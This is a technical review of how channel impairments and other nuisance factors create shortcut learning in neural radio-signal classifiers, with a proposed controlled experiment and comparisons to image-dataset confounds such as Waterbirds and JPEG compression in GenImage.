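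The fading step is the most direct test of random channels. Without simulated fading, every training example has the same ideal channel, which leaves the signal unchanged. Using random channels instead improved accuracy on real signals. But this step made the signals both more varied and more distorted, and either change could have helped. A twelfth training set, with one severe fading channel applied to every example, would have separated the effects of variety and distortion.

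### Why the order matters

Scholl's first eight sets add impairments cumulatively, so the measured effect of each impairment depends on those added before it. Suppose a network is 40% accurate when trained with neither impairment A nor B, 70% accurate with either one, and 75% accurate with both. If a researcher adds A first, A appears to add 30 points and B only 5, while adding B first reverses the figures.

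Random phase may have done so little because the training signals already had random frequency offsets. Each example lasts about a third of a second, so an offset of 3 Hz rotates the signal through a full circle, and nearly 99% of the random offsets were larger than that. The network had therefore already trained on almost every phase. Scholl concludes that the network does not respond to absolute phase, but random phase might have helped more if Scholl had added it first.

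Another approach is to start with every impairment and leave out one at a time. *Sim2Field* (2025) does this for a network that estimates channels. Each test leaves one of three impairments out of the training data but keeps all three in the test data: timing offsets, the receiver's filter, and differences in power between antennas. Leaving them out raised the squared error by up to about 20%, 8% and 16%, respectively.

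Leaving out one impairment has the opposite weakness, because it undervalues impairments that can substitute for each other. In the example with A and B, removing either lowers the score by only 5 points, but removing both lowers it by 35. Testing every combination would avoid both problems. With six kinds of impairment there are 64 combinations, so training five networks on each would take 320 training runs, compared with Scholl's 55.

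Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux (2020), in *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments*, studied frequency offset in more detail. They trained a network on simulated signals from seven modulation schemes, with random phases, delays, pulse shapes and sampling rates but no frequency offset. They then tested it with relative frequency offsets from 0.000001 to 0.5. Accuracy began to fall at an offset of 0.0001 and had collapsed by 0.01. Briefly retraining the network on signals with random offsets restored good accuracy at large offsets.

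The paper describes the offset as a fraction of the carrier frequency, but the simulation has no carrier, so the offset is probably a fraction of the sampling rate. If so, accuracy began to fall when the offset rotated the signal by about a tenth of a turn over the 1,024 samples of an example, and had collapsed by the time the rotation reached about ten turns.

A network trained only on signals of 1,024 samples lost accuracy more sharply than one trained on random lengths from 16 to 1,024. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux suggest that the first network had overfitted to long signals. Length was the same for every class, so this is another case where a shared constant made a classifier less robust. All the signals were simulated without echoes, so the study provides no evidence about multipath.

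### What the Sig53 experiments measured

Boegner and colleagues randomised the impairments in Sig53 so that networks could not rely on a common channel, but their experiments tested something else. They trained two networks on impaired signals in three ways:

| Network | Static data | Augmented data | Freshly generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) | 67.46% | 67.78% | 69.73% |
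| XCiT-Tiny12 (transformer) | 70.22% | 71.15% | 71.16% |

The static data are the 5.3 million training examples in Sig53. For the second column, Boegner and colleagues altered these examples during training, for instance by reversing them in time, dropping samples or swapping I and Q. They deliberately left out the impairments used to make the dataset. For the third column, TorchSig generated new signals with new random impairments throughout training, totalling 32 million different examples.

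The increase from 67.5% to 71.2% overstates the effect of the data because it also includes a change of network. Switching from EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, to XCiT-Tiny12, a transformer, added 2.8 percentage points on static data. Fresh data added 2.3 points for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.9 for XCiT-Tiny12. Augmentation gave XCiT-Tiny12 nearly all of the improvement that fresh data did, but it did little for EfficientNet-B4.

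All three kinds of training data had random impairments, and the test examples came from the same distributions. The differences in results therefore mainly show how much having more examples reduces overfitting. With static data, each network passed through the training set about six times, and EfficientNet-B4 overfitted. Fresh data prevented this overfitting but included new messages and pulse shapes as well as new channels, so the experiment cannot show how much the new channels contributed.

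Boegner and colleagues also trained networks on RadioML 2018. The smallest EfficientNet overfitted quickly, and with augmentation a much larger version did no better than the small one. They conclude that the signals are too simple for modern networks, but their results do not show whether this simplicity comes from the channels, the classes or something else.

Boegner and colleagues argue for randomising the impairments in Sig53, but they did not test whether this helps. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares common impairments with randomised ones. RML22 does not settle the question either, because Sathyanarayanan and colleagues corrected several faults in RadioML 2016 at once.

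### Synthetic, recorded and augmented signals

Scholl's results suggest that simulated training data can work very well, but Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning RF Systems*, had much less success. They used signals recorded with two weatherproofed software radios at a Virginia Tech farm over four months. About 2.1 million recordings per class were available for training, and another 240,000 per class served as the test set. They trained the same kind of network on five types of data:

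- recordings alone;
- recordings and altered copies, with the alterations drawn from ranges chosen in advance;
- recordings and altered copies, with the alterations drawn from distributions measured in the recordings;
- simulated signals using the ranges chosen in advance;
- simulated signals using the measured distributions.

The simulations and alterations varied only the SNR, the frequency offset and the sampling rate. They left out echoes, fading and hardware flaws.

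Networks trained only on simulated signals did well on other simulated signals, but their accuracy on recordings was generally no more than twice that of guessing, or about 20% with ten classes. Replacing the ranges chosen in advance with the measured distributions hardly helped, multiplying average accuracy by 1.05 with three classes, 1.08 with five and 0.95 with ten. Clark and colleagues conclude that a simulation has to include the path between the two radios.

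That is a plausible reason for the poor results, but it cannot fully explain why they differ from Scholl's, because Scholl's clean training signals had no simulated path either and gave about eight times the accuracy of guessing. The difference in tasks probably matters too. Many of Scholl's signal types differ in symbol rate or in the number and spacing of their tones, which echoes do not change. Clark and colleagues' classes include BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which differ mainly in their constellations, and echoes can make one constellation look like another.

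More recent results are also mixed. *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* (2025) reported that features learned only from synthetic signals worked well on real signals from practical wireless protocols. *CorteXforge* (2026) found that networks trained on RadioML 2018 lost accuracy on new over-the-air recordings.

*CSI Simulation* (2026) isolates the effect of the simulator more directly. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier to detect jamming in simulated data, then tested them on real jamming. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The average AUC was 0.522 with a simulator that only added noise, 0.904 with the best simulator and 0.967 with real training data.

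Three of the five classifiers did worse than guessing after training with the simpler simulator. Real receivers adjust their gain automatically, which compresses differences in amplitude. The simpler simulator did not model this and exaggerated how much jamming changes the amplitude, so the classifiers learned decision boundaries that misclassified real signals. An unrealistic distortion can therefore create a new shortcut.

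In Clark and colleagues' study, augmentation was much more useful than simulation. Among training sets of the same total size, recordings worked best, followed by altered copies based on the measured distributions and then copies based on the chosen ranges. But altered copies are easy to make, and for a given number of recordings, adding copies based on the measured distributions gave the highest accuracy. When recordings were scarce, some networks learned successfully only with the added copies.

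These comparisons probably favour recordings, because the training and test signals came from the same radios at the same site. A network could have learned features of that link that would not help elsewhere. More recordings also take time to collect. Clark and colleagues estimate that reaching 95% accuracy with ten classes would take 1,093 days of continuous recording, although they extrapolated far beyond their data to get this figure.

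### Training sets with more or less varied channels

A few experiments, mostly in transmitter identification, come closer to testing channel variety itself. For example, Morin and colleagues compared setups with and without a moving robot, although none of their setups had one channel shared by all the radios.

*Division-based Receiver-agnostic RFF Identification in WiFi Systems* (2025) similarly varied the conditions, recording ten WiFi devices in a crowded office with a clear line of sight, with a blocked line of sight, and with movement. The researchers trained a network on each condition and tested it on all three with a different receiver. Accuracy generally fell when the condition changed, but networks trained on the recordings with movement did consistently well. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of channels in those recordings.

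Varying the training data helped even though the researchers' main method, like that of Shen and colleagues, had already cancelled most of the channel's effect by division. The researchers attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to a small channel effect left in the features.

Recording with several receivers can also vary the channels in the training data, since each receiver has its own path from every transmitter. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) tested networks on recordings from three other days. The proposed method's average accuracy was 67.8% with two receivers in the training data and 78.7% with five. The other methods also improved with more receivers. However, each added receiver brings its own hardware flaws and possibly more training examples, as well as new paths, so the gain may not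 come from the channels alone.

*Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) trained three different networks on recordings of six transmitters, made by 12 receivers on three days, and tested them on recordings the same receivers made about a week later. The networks were 88.4%, 92.3% and 93.7% accurate. The researchers argue that varied training data matters more than network design for coping with changes over time. They may be right, but all three networks trained on recordings from all 12 receivers, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have performed with less varied training data.

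*Achieving Robust Channel Estimation Neural Networks by Designed Training Data* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison on a different task, channel estimation. A network trained only on flat fading had the lowest error on flat fading but did badly on other channels. A network trained on a specially designed, harder channel did well across a range of channels, but its error on flat fading was higher than the specialised network's. The researchers describe this higher error as a trade-off for generalising.

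For modulation classification, *DKDNet* (2026) introduces seven datasets built with RadioML's code, one for each channel condition. All have the same 11 schemes, so researchers could train on one condition and test on another. However, in the four datasets that include a frequency offset, the offset is still almost constant, at 50 Hz with a random variation of 0.01 Hz. It rotates every signal by about 11.5 degrees over 128 samples, so a network could learn to depend on it.

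None of these studies compares a shared fixed channel with random channels in modulation classification while keeping everything else the same.

### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would need four training sets, one for each way of assigning channels to classes: a shared fixed channel, class-specific fixed channels, matched draws and independent draws. The clean version of Sig53 would be a convenient starting point. A researcher could select modulation schemes with the same number of samples per symbol, such as the PSK and QAM families, and apply all four channel assignments to the same signals.

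Each trained network would then take four tests, all with signals that were not in the training data:

- **Old channels.** The channels are assigned as they were in training.
- **New shared channel.** Every class has the same channel, which was not in the training data.
- **Swapped channels.** Each class has the channels that another class had in training.
- **Fresh random channels.** Each example has a new channel, drawn without regard to its class.

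The second and fourth tests would be the same for all the networks, but the first and third would have to match the channels in each network's training set.

This design has small precedents. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers with and without a misleading background sound and tested each on both kinds of recording. The classifiers appeared to use the background in four of five pairs of sounds but not in the fifth, a dog with a clock, so a confound in the data does not always become a shortcut.

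*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* includes a test similar to swapping channels. A small network learned to recognise four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. It was 89.4% accurate when texture and shape matched but 5.6% when they conflicted, far below the 25% expected from guessing. When training began with random textures, accuracy was 87.7% on matching images and 81.2% on conflicting ones.

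The table gives predictions for the radio experiment, not results. They follow from the BPSK and QPSK example and from the experiments on transmitter identification:

| Training channels | Old channels | New shared channel | Swapped channels | Fresh random channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fixed | High | Much lower | No change from old | Much lower |
| Class-specific fixed | Highest | Close to guessing | Below guessing | Close to guessing |
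| Matched draws | Slightly lower than shared fixed | Similar to old | No change from old | Similar to old |
| Independent draws | Slightly lower than shared fixed | Similar to old | Almost no change from old | Similar to old |

Swapping channels between classes would distinguish a fixed channel shared by all classes from fixed channels specific to each class. The swap changes nothing if the channel is shared, but it misleads a network that recognises class-specific channels. It should also slightly affect a network trained with independently drawn channels if chance differences between the classes' channels remain in its training data.

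The test in the first row would address the concern that Boegner and colleagues raised. If networks trained on a shared fixed channel kept most of their accuracy on new channels, a common channel would be a much smaller problem than they feared. It is hard to predict how far accuracy would fall, because such networks may still learn a rule that works on new channels.

Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

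- The fixed channels should come from the same distribution as the random ones, so that the training sets differ in variety but not in average severity.
- The researcher should repeat the experiment with perhaps ten choices of fixed channel, because a single choice might happen to be mild.
- Phase, frequency offset and noise should vary randomly in all four sets, with the noise level set after the signal has passed through the channel. Otherwise a weak channel could reveal the class through its low SNR.
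- Each set should have the same number of examples.

The experiment would take 200 training runs, with five networks for each training set and ten choices of channel. That is more than Scholl's 55, but Clark and colleagues planned their study around hundreds to thousands of networks.

The new channels should also range from similar to the training channels to very different from them. In simulations of transmitter identification, *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* found that changing from Rician to Rayleigh fading made little difference. Changing the typical delays and strengths of the echoes reduced accuracy by more than 45% at an SNR of 30 dB for two networks that used IQ samples, but by only 5% to 8% for a network that used the signal's spectrum. The predictions of similar accuracy in the last two rows therefore apply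 only to new channels from the same distribution as the training channels. If the echoes were longer than any in training, accuracy would probably fall in those rows too.

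## Tests on channels, receivers and datasets not seen in training

A test can expose a shortcut only if it changes what the shortcut depends on, such as the channel, the receiver, the recording session or the day. Most such tests change several things at once, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean the network had learned a shortcut.

### Splitting by group instead of by example

A group split puts all the examples that share a channel, recording, receiver or day into the same set, either training or test, rather than assigning each example separately.

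The held-out groups determine what the score measures. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones fly, argues that these groups should resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. A classifier for one fixed receiver needs a test on new days, while software for many receivers needs a test on new receivers. A random split can be appropriate, but it measures performance on more data from the same recordings.

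Splitting data by group can still overstate performance if the groups are too narrow. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts which lines of a program will be deleted, and measures how often the model puts pairs of lines in the right order. The result was 0.83 with a split by file, about 0.75 with a split by commit (a set of changes saved together) and 0.72 when the test data came from a later period than the training data. Splitting by file was not enough because one commit can add lines to several files, and those lines tend to be deleted or kept together. Similarly, splitting radio data by recording is not enough if several recordings share one day's channel.

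*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a random split of network traffic with a split by capture file. Recall, the share of attacks that the model found, was 80.6% with the split by file and 93.5% with the random split. The study also measured macro-F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and averages the result over the classes. Macro-F1 hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the difference between the splits by itself. When the model could use the time of capture, the two splits gave almost the same recall, because the timestamps were a shortcut that worked across all the files. Splitting by group, such as by capture file, does not detect a shortcut that the training and test groups share.

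Overlapping windows, like those in O'Shea and Corgan's early radio data, make random splits even less reliable. If each window has $L$ samples and starts $s$ samples after the start of the previous one, neighbouring windows share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their samples. This fraction is 99.86% in one setting of *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026). In that study, increasing the step $s$ from 2 to 100 samples lowered the median precision on random splits by 0.256. Larger steps also leave fewer training windows, which may explain part of the fall. Splitting by device or by person avoids the problem, because windows from different devices or people never overlap.

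Some radio datasets are large enough for several kinds of group split. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* uses WiSig, which contains recordings of 174 WiFi transmitters made by 41 receivers on four days within a month. A researcher can hold out receivers, days or both.

### New simulated channels

In *ALF*, Li, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for modulation classification on new channels. It is part of WaveScene, a set of 7.82 million simulated recordings with 32 signal classes, including ordinary modulation schemes, communication protocols and radar. The channels follow standard models of cities, countryside and indoor spaces.

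The benchmark has 300,000 recordings, 9,375 from each class. None of their channels appears in the development data, which Li and colleagues used for training and validation. They define a channel by its scene, layout, random variation, carrier frequency and propagation state, such as whether the direct path is clear. Holding out the whole combination prevents a channel from the development data from reappearing in the benchmark with a different signal or noise.

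They compared four encoders. They froze each encoder, trained a small classifier on its features with 5 million recordings, and tested it on old and new channels. The two test sets have the same mix of classes, scenes and propagation states. The table gives macro-F1:

| Encoder | Channels from the development data | New channels |
|---|---|---|
| ALF | 99.21% | 99.37% |
| IQFormer | 66.18% | 67.11% |
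| IQFM | 60.00% | 60.64% |
| WavesFM | 50.35% | 51.08% |

Every encoder did slightly better on the new channels, so that test set is probably a little easier. The WavesFM result supports this explanation, because its encoder had not trained on WaveScene at all, although its classifier had. The classifiers also estimated the SNR more accurately on the new channels. On the harder task of picking a recording's full set of six labels from 300,000 candidates, ALF's first choice was right slightly less often on new channels (27.72%) than on old ones (28.17%).

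These results fit the theory that training on many channels stops a network from depending on any one of them. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison network on one channel or a few, so the results do not show what happens with less variety. They describe the benchmark as a controlled test of new channels, not a severe change in conditions.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what varies in real radio. Each channel stays constant throughout a recording, so there is no movement. The recordings contain no carrier frequency offset, clock error, IQ imbalance, amplifier distortion or interference from other transmitters.

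The benchmark also does not test new messages, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Every communication signal takes its bits from the start of the same fixed stream, and all the recordings are aligned in time. The dataset has only 1,066 clean waveforms, each used in about 7,300 recordings on average, so the held-out recordings appear to contain the same waveforms as the training data. A network could do well partly by recognising those particular waveforms, much as it could by recognising a shared fixed channel.

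ALF uses the whole recording, which has at least 2,048 samples, while the other encoders use only 256, so its large lead over them is not evidence that it handles new channels better.

ALF can also generate signals. Classifiers trained only on its output were 84.5% accurate on held-out WaveScene recordings, compared with about 61% for classifiers trained on the next best generator's output. The WaveScene recordings are also simulated, although Li and colleagues call this testing on "real" data.

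### Controls in a jamming dataset

In *WiFiSpectralJam*, Herzalla, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in real recordings. The task is to detect jamming (deliberate interference) from the signal measurements that an ordinary WiFi chip reports. The dataset has 96,090 files containing about 523 million of these reports. Everything in a file comes from the same conditions, so Herzalla and colleagues kept each file entirely in either the training set or the test set.

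Six types of classifier, trained and tested on a random split of the files, had F1 scores from 0.965 to 1, the maximum. Two features of the dataset could have made these scores misleadingly high.

The first was the place of recording. All the jamming took place in a shielded chamber, while 73% of the files without jamming came from ordinary rooms, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the chamber. When Herzalla and colleagues used only files from the chamber, the scores stayed close to perfect, so jamming can be detected without cues from the place of recording. However, the classifiers trained on all the files may still have relied on those cues.

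The second was the chip's estimate of background noise. In one of the two scanning modes, it was almost exactly −102 dBm in every file with jamming but varied in files without it. The classifiers used 63 features, nine summaries of each of seven measurements. Herzalla and colleagues removed the nine noise summaries and retrained the classifiers. On a random split of all the data, F1 for logistic regression fell only from 0.972 to 0.967, and F1 for the random forest still rounded to 1.000.

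The classifiers can therefore score well when retrained without the noise features, but some relied on them when they were available. Herzalla and colleagues measured this reliance by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and checking how much worse the trained classifier became. Logistic regression depended most on the maximum noise estimate, but after retraining without the noise features it relied on others, such as gain and power.

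They also tested the classifiers on held-out jamming conditions. They set the threshold for F1 at 0.5. AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, is the chance that a random file with jamming scores higher than a random file without it.

| Held-out condition | Classifier | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-tone jamming | Random forest | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Single-tone jamming | Logistic regression | 0.006 | 0.017 |
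| Weakest 5 GHz jamming, passive scan | Random forest | 0.000 | 0.973 |
| Weakest jamming, active scan | Random forest | 0.632 | 0.999 |

The first two rows have almost the same F1 for very different reasons. The random forest gave practically every single-tone file a higher score than the files without jamming, but none of those scores reached 0.5, so a lower threshold would have separated the two groups. Logistic regression applied a rule learned from other types of jamming and gave nearly all the single-tone files lower scores than the clean files, so changing the threshold would not help.

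Choosing a new threshold on the test files would make the result look better than it is. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing it on separate validation data. A researcher testing on a new kind of jamming would therefore need extra examples of that jamming to choose the threshold.

Changing the scanning mode between training and testing caused more general failures. In an active scan, the chip keeps returning to its operating channel, while in a passive scan it sweeps through the channels in order. The best F1 was 0.44 for classifiers trained on active scans and tested on passive ones, and 0.56 for the reverse. AUC also fell, so the threshold was not the only problem. The two modes also had different jamming powers and frequencies, so the scanning mode may not be the main cause.

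Noise features sometimes helped in these tests. Removing them lowered LightGBM's F1 from 0.56 to 0.13, so a feature that looks like a shortcut in one test can be useful in another.

Herzalla and colleagues recorded jamming only in the chamber, with the jammer always 20 centimetres from the receiver, so none of these tests measures how well the classifiers would detect jamming in an ordinary building.

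### A receiver reserved for testing

*CorteXforge* tests modulation classifiers on signals sent between real radios. Its dataset, ModForge, has 2.97 million examples of the same 24 modulation schemes as RadioML 2018. Four software radios in a shielded room took turns as the receiver while the other three transmitted. The researchers used signals received by three of the radios for training and validation, and signals received by the fourth for testing.

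A convolutional network trained on RadioML 2018 was 61.4% accurate on held-out RadioML signals but only 23.2% accurate on ModForge, where guessing would score about 4%. Its accuracy rose above 90% at high SNR on RadioML but showed no clear rise with SNR on ModForge, so noise alone does not explain the lower accuracy on ModForge.

The researchers then trained the same network on between 0.1% and 100% of the ModForge training data, starting either from scratch or from the version trained on RadioML, and tested it on the reserved receiver. Starting from the RadioML version always did at least as well, and it helped most when there was little ModForge data. The paper shows these accuracies only in a graph, but the benefit suggests that the network had learned something useful from RadioML even though its predictions on ModForge had been poor.

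The cause of the fall from 61.4% to 23.2% is unclear because the datasets differ in their channels and hardware, and possibly in their symbol rates and in how many examples they have at each SNR. A mismatch in symbol rate could cause much of the fall by itself, since Sathyanarayanan's networks did no better than guessing when the number of samples per symbol changed.

The networks trained on ModForge were tested on a new receiver, but possibly not on new channels. The test receiver, the fourth radio, also transmitted to the other three, and those recordings were available for training. A radio path is normally the same in both directions, so if nothing in the room moved, the test signals crossed the same paths in reverse. The researchers acknowledge that the split does not test new propagation conditions, because all the radios were in one room.

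One test receiver is also a small sample, however many examples it records. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* tested transmitter identification with twenty receivers, using only strong signals so that noise would not obscure the differences. Networks that used IQ samples did much worse than other methods on some receivers, including three of the same model, but about as well or slightly better on others. Holding out each of ModForge's four receivers in turn for testing would give some idea of how much the result depends on the receiver.

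### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) had reported a similar failure three years earlier in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*. They used two datasets, RadioML 2018 and an independently simulated one from the CSP Blog, a website about signal processing. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, on each dataset and tested them on the other.

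After training on RadioML, both networks were about 20% accurate on the CSP Blog signals at every SNR. When they were trained on the CSP Blog signals and tested on RadioML, accuracy rose once the SNR passed about 0 dB and levelled off at around 50% for the residual network and 60% for the convolutional one. The residual network still recognised three of the six modulation schemes that the datasets share, and the convolutional network recognised four.

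The CSP Blog signals have more varied frequency offsets, symbol rates, pulse shapes and power levels, which may explain why training on them worked better. But the two tests were not equally difficult, because SNR in the CSP Blog dataset includes only the noise within the signal's band, while SNR in RadioML includes noise across the whole recorded band. By RadioML's definition, the CSP Blog signals have an SNR about 8 dB lower than labelled.

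*Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* trained a more recent network only on simulated signals from 1,000 invented wireless protocols, with random phases, frequency offsets and channels. It then tested how well the network could detect whether two real recordings contained the same type of signal, using 18 types that were not in the training data. With the threshold set so that the network wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different types, the best version found about 70% of the true matches, compared with 26% for the better set of hand-designed features.

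For ten of the 18 types, however, all the recordings came from a single device. Matching pairs therefore shared the same hardware and perhaps similar channels, which could have made them easier to match.

### Telling a shortcut from a harder test

Snoap (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals*, gives a comparison that is easier to interpret. It uses two versions of the CSP Blog data, from 2018 and 2022, with the same eight modulation schemes and similar pulse shapes. Their symbol rates overlap substantially, but their ranges of frequency offset do not overlap at all. Snoap trained a capsule network, which has a separate branch for each scheme:

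| Training data | Tested on 2018 data | Tested on 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 data | 93.7% | 27.9% |
| 2022 data | 26.2% | 97.5% |

These figures make it possible to separate the difficulty of the test from the effect of training under different conditions. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a network trained under conditions $i$ and tested on new examples from conditions $j$. Then

$$A_{11}-A_{12}=(A_{11}-A_{22})+(A_{22}-A_{12})$$

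The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two datasets. The second is the accuracy lost by training under the wrong conditions. For the network trained on the 2018 data,

$$93.7-27.9=(93.7-97.5)+(97.5-27.9)=-3.8+69.6$$

The 2022 data were easier, probably because they have less noise, so the fall in accuracy cannot be due to a harder test. The network was 94.5% accurate when Snoap trained and tested it on a mixture of both datasets, so one network could handle both sets of conditions if it had trained on them.

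Frequency offset is the most likely cause because the two ranges do not overlap. Cekic and colleagues also found that networks failed at offsets outside those in training. Snoap did not change the offset alone, but a researcher could test this explanation by shifting the 2022 signals into the 2018 range and checking whether accuracy recovers.

Snoap found that networks transferred better between the datasets when they used cyclic cumulants, statistics that capture repeating patterns in a signal. Networks with built-in layers that raise the samples to a power and then take a Fourier transform also transferred better. These layers can help because, for example, squaring BPSK samples leaves only a steady rotation at twice the frequency offset, which a Fourier transform turns into a sharp peak. Changing the offset only moves the peak, so a network can recognise BPSK without depending on a particular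 offset.

The second bracket in the formula can still include several causes. To test one suspected factor, such as the channel, a researcher needs three networks of the same design, trained on equal amounts of data and tested on the same new conditions. The first trains on the original data, the second on the original data with the suspected factor randomised, and the third on separate examples from the new conditions. If one cause dominates, the results should follow one of these patterns:

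| Main cause of the lower score | Original data | Suspected factor randomised | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut based on the suspected factor | Low | High | High |
| Harder test set | Low | Low | Low |
| Some other difference | Low | Low | High |

The randomised values have to cover those in the test, or the second network could fail even if the suspected factor was the cause. If several causes matter, the second network's score should fall between the other two, and its position between them roughly indicates how much the suspected factor contributed.

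*CorteXforge* already includes the first and third of these networks, trained on RadioML 2018 and ModForge respectively. For the second, the researchers would need to simulate RadioML's signals again with a much wider range of channels, keeping everything else the same. If that network did nearly as well on ModForge as the one trained on it, a lack of variety in RadioML's channels would explain most of the fall.

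## The same design problem in images, medical scans and agent benchmarks

Designers of other benchmarks face the same choices about nuisance factors. A photograph's background, an image's file format or the layout of a folder of documents can affect a classifier much as a radio channel does. Most published experiments link one of these factors to the label, as in the class-specific arrangement, and then test on data where that link is missing or reversed.

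### Tints and backgrounds tied to the class

Tinted-CIFAR10 gives each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 its own colour tint. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary network trained on it was 16.45% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 94.84% for the paper's baseline on untinted CIFAR-10. The test images presumably lacked the matching tints, since a network that had learned the ten colours would otherwise have scored close to 100%. Guiding training with a language model raised accuracy to at most 18.51%.

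Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared different kinds of shortcut. They placed items of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset on CIFAR-10 photographs and tied one of three cues to the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. As this share rose, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on those with random cues. The fall was steepest for the square and the colour cast.

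The best remedy was also training the network on copies that showed only the clothing. This raised accuracy with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It worked for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds but was less reliable for the colour cast, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed. A radio channel is more like the colour cast, because it alters every sample and nobody can crop it out.

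Dembinsky and colleagues also tried penalising networks whose most influential pixels lay outside the clothing. Maps of the influential pixels scored up to 14 points higher on agreement with the object's outline, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut. For every remedy, they chose the strength that did best on the random-cue test, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

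Waterbirds is a widely used dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The table combines the group sizes in its standard training set with the accuracy of Gowda and colleagues' ordinary network:

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 95.29% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 40.77% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 76.95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 12.53% |

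With two classes, guessing would score 50%, so the network usually followed the background when it conflicted with the bird. The overall accuracy of 62.60% doesn't show how badly the network did on the rarest group.

### Repainting backgrounds with a generative model

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) randomised the backgrounds of training photographs in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. One model finds the object in each photograph, another traces its outline, and an image generator repaints everything else from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest", producing four variants per photograph. The researchers can therefore put any of the 1,113 waterbirds on land, instead of relying on the 56 already shown there.

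They first use contrastive training, with two variants of the same object as each matching pair. They then train the network on the labels with GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever combination of class and background has the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in three datasets:

| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
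| GroupDRO on the original images | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Repainted backgrounds, contrastive training and GroupDRO | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The ordinary network did much better on Waterbirds here than in Gowda and colleagues' study, perhaps because Yadav and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

Random backgrounds alone do not explain the results. Without the contrastive step, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly below GroupDRO on the original images. The advantage over GroupDRO was much larger on the other two datasets, but on NICO++ an existing method that retrains only the network's last layer reached 87.3%. Ordinary training on the repainted images would have been a more direct test of randomisation.

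A repainted background replaces the original one, whereas a random channel added to a radio recording leaves the original channel in place. Only traces of the old background should remain, such as the light on the bird or a strip left where the outline was inaccurate.

### File formats: equalising or randomising

GenImage, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, contains an accidental confound, which *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines. The benchmark combines real photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96, and JPEG compression discards some detail. The generated images are PNG files, which keep all the detail. A detector can therefore separate most real images from generated ones by looking for traces of JPEG compression.

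When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, detectors labelled many of them real, even when the compression was light (quality 95). The compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which have no such traces. One detector classified 80.45% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This improvement is hard to explain unless the detector was using compression as a sign that an image was real.

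The dataset in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) has an even stronger confound. A JPEG file's quantisation table sets how coarsely the file stores each level of detail. All the real images in the dataset share one table and all the generated images share another, so a program could tell the two classes apart from the file header alone.

To remove the difference in GenImage, Grommelt and colleagues selected real training images of quality 96 and compressed the generated ones to the same quality. The table gives average accuracy across generators, where guessing would score 50%:

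| Quality of test images | Original training data | All training images at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Giving every training image the same compression removed the confound but left something like a shared fixed channel. Accuracy still fell as the test images moved further from quality 96, although heavy compression also destroys genuine evidence. In a later experiment, Grommelt and colleagues compressed PNG test images to quality 96 because the detector had never trained on uncompressed images.

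They argue that random JPEG compression would not fully remove the confound in such data. It makes the two classes' quality settings overlap more, but the photographs are compressed twice and the generated images only once. The second compression does not erase the first, just as an added random channel does not erase the recorded one.

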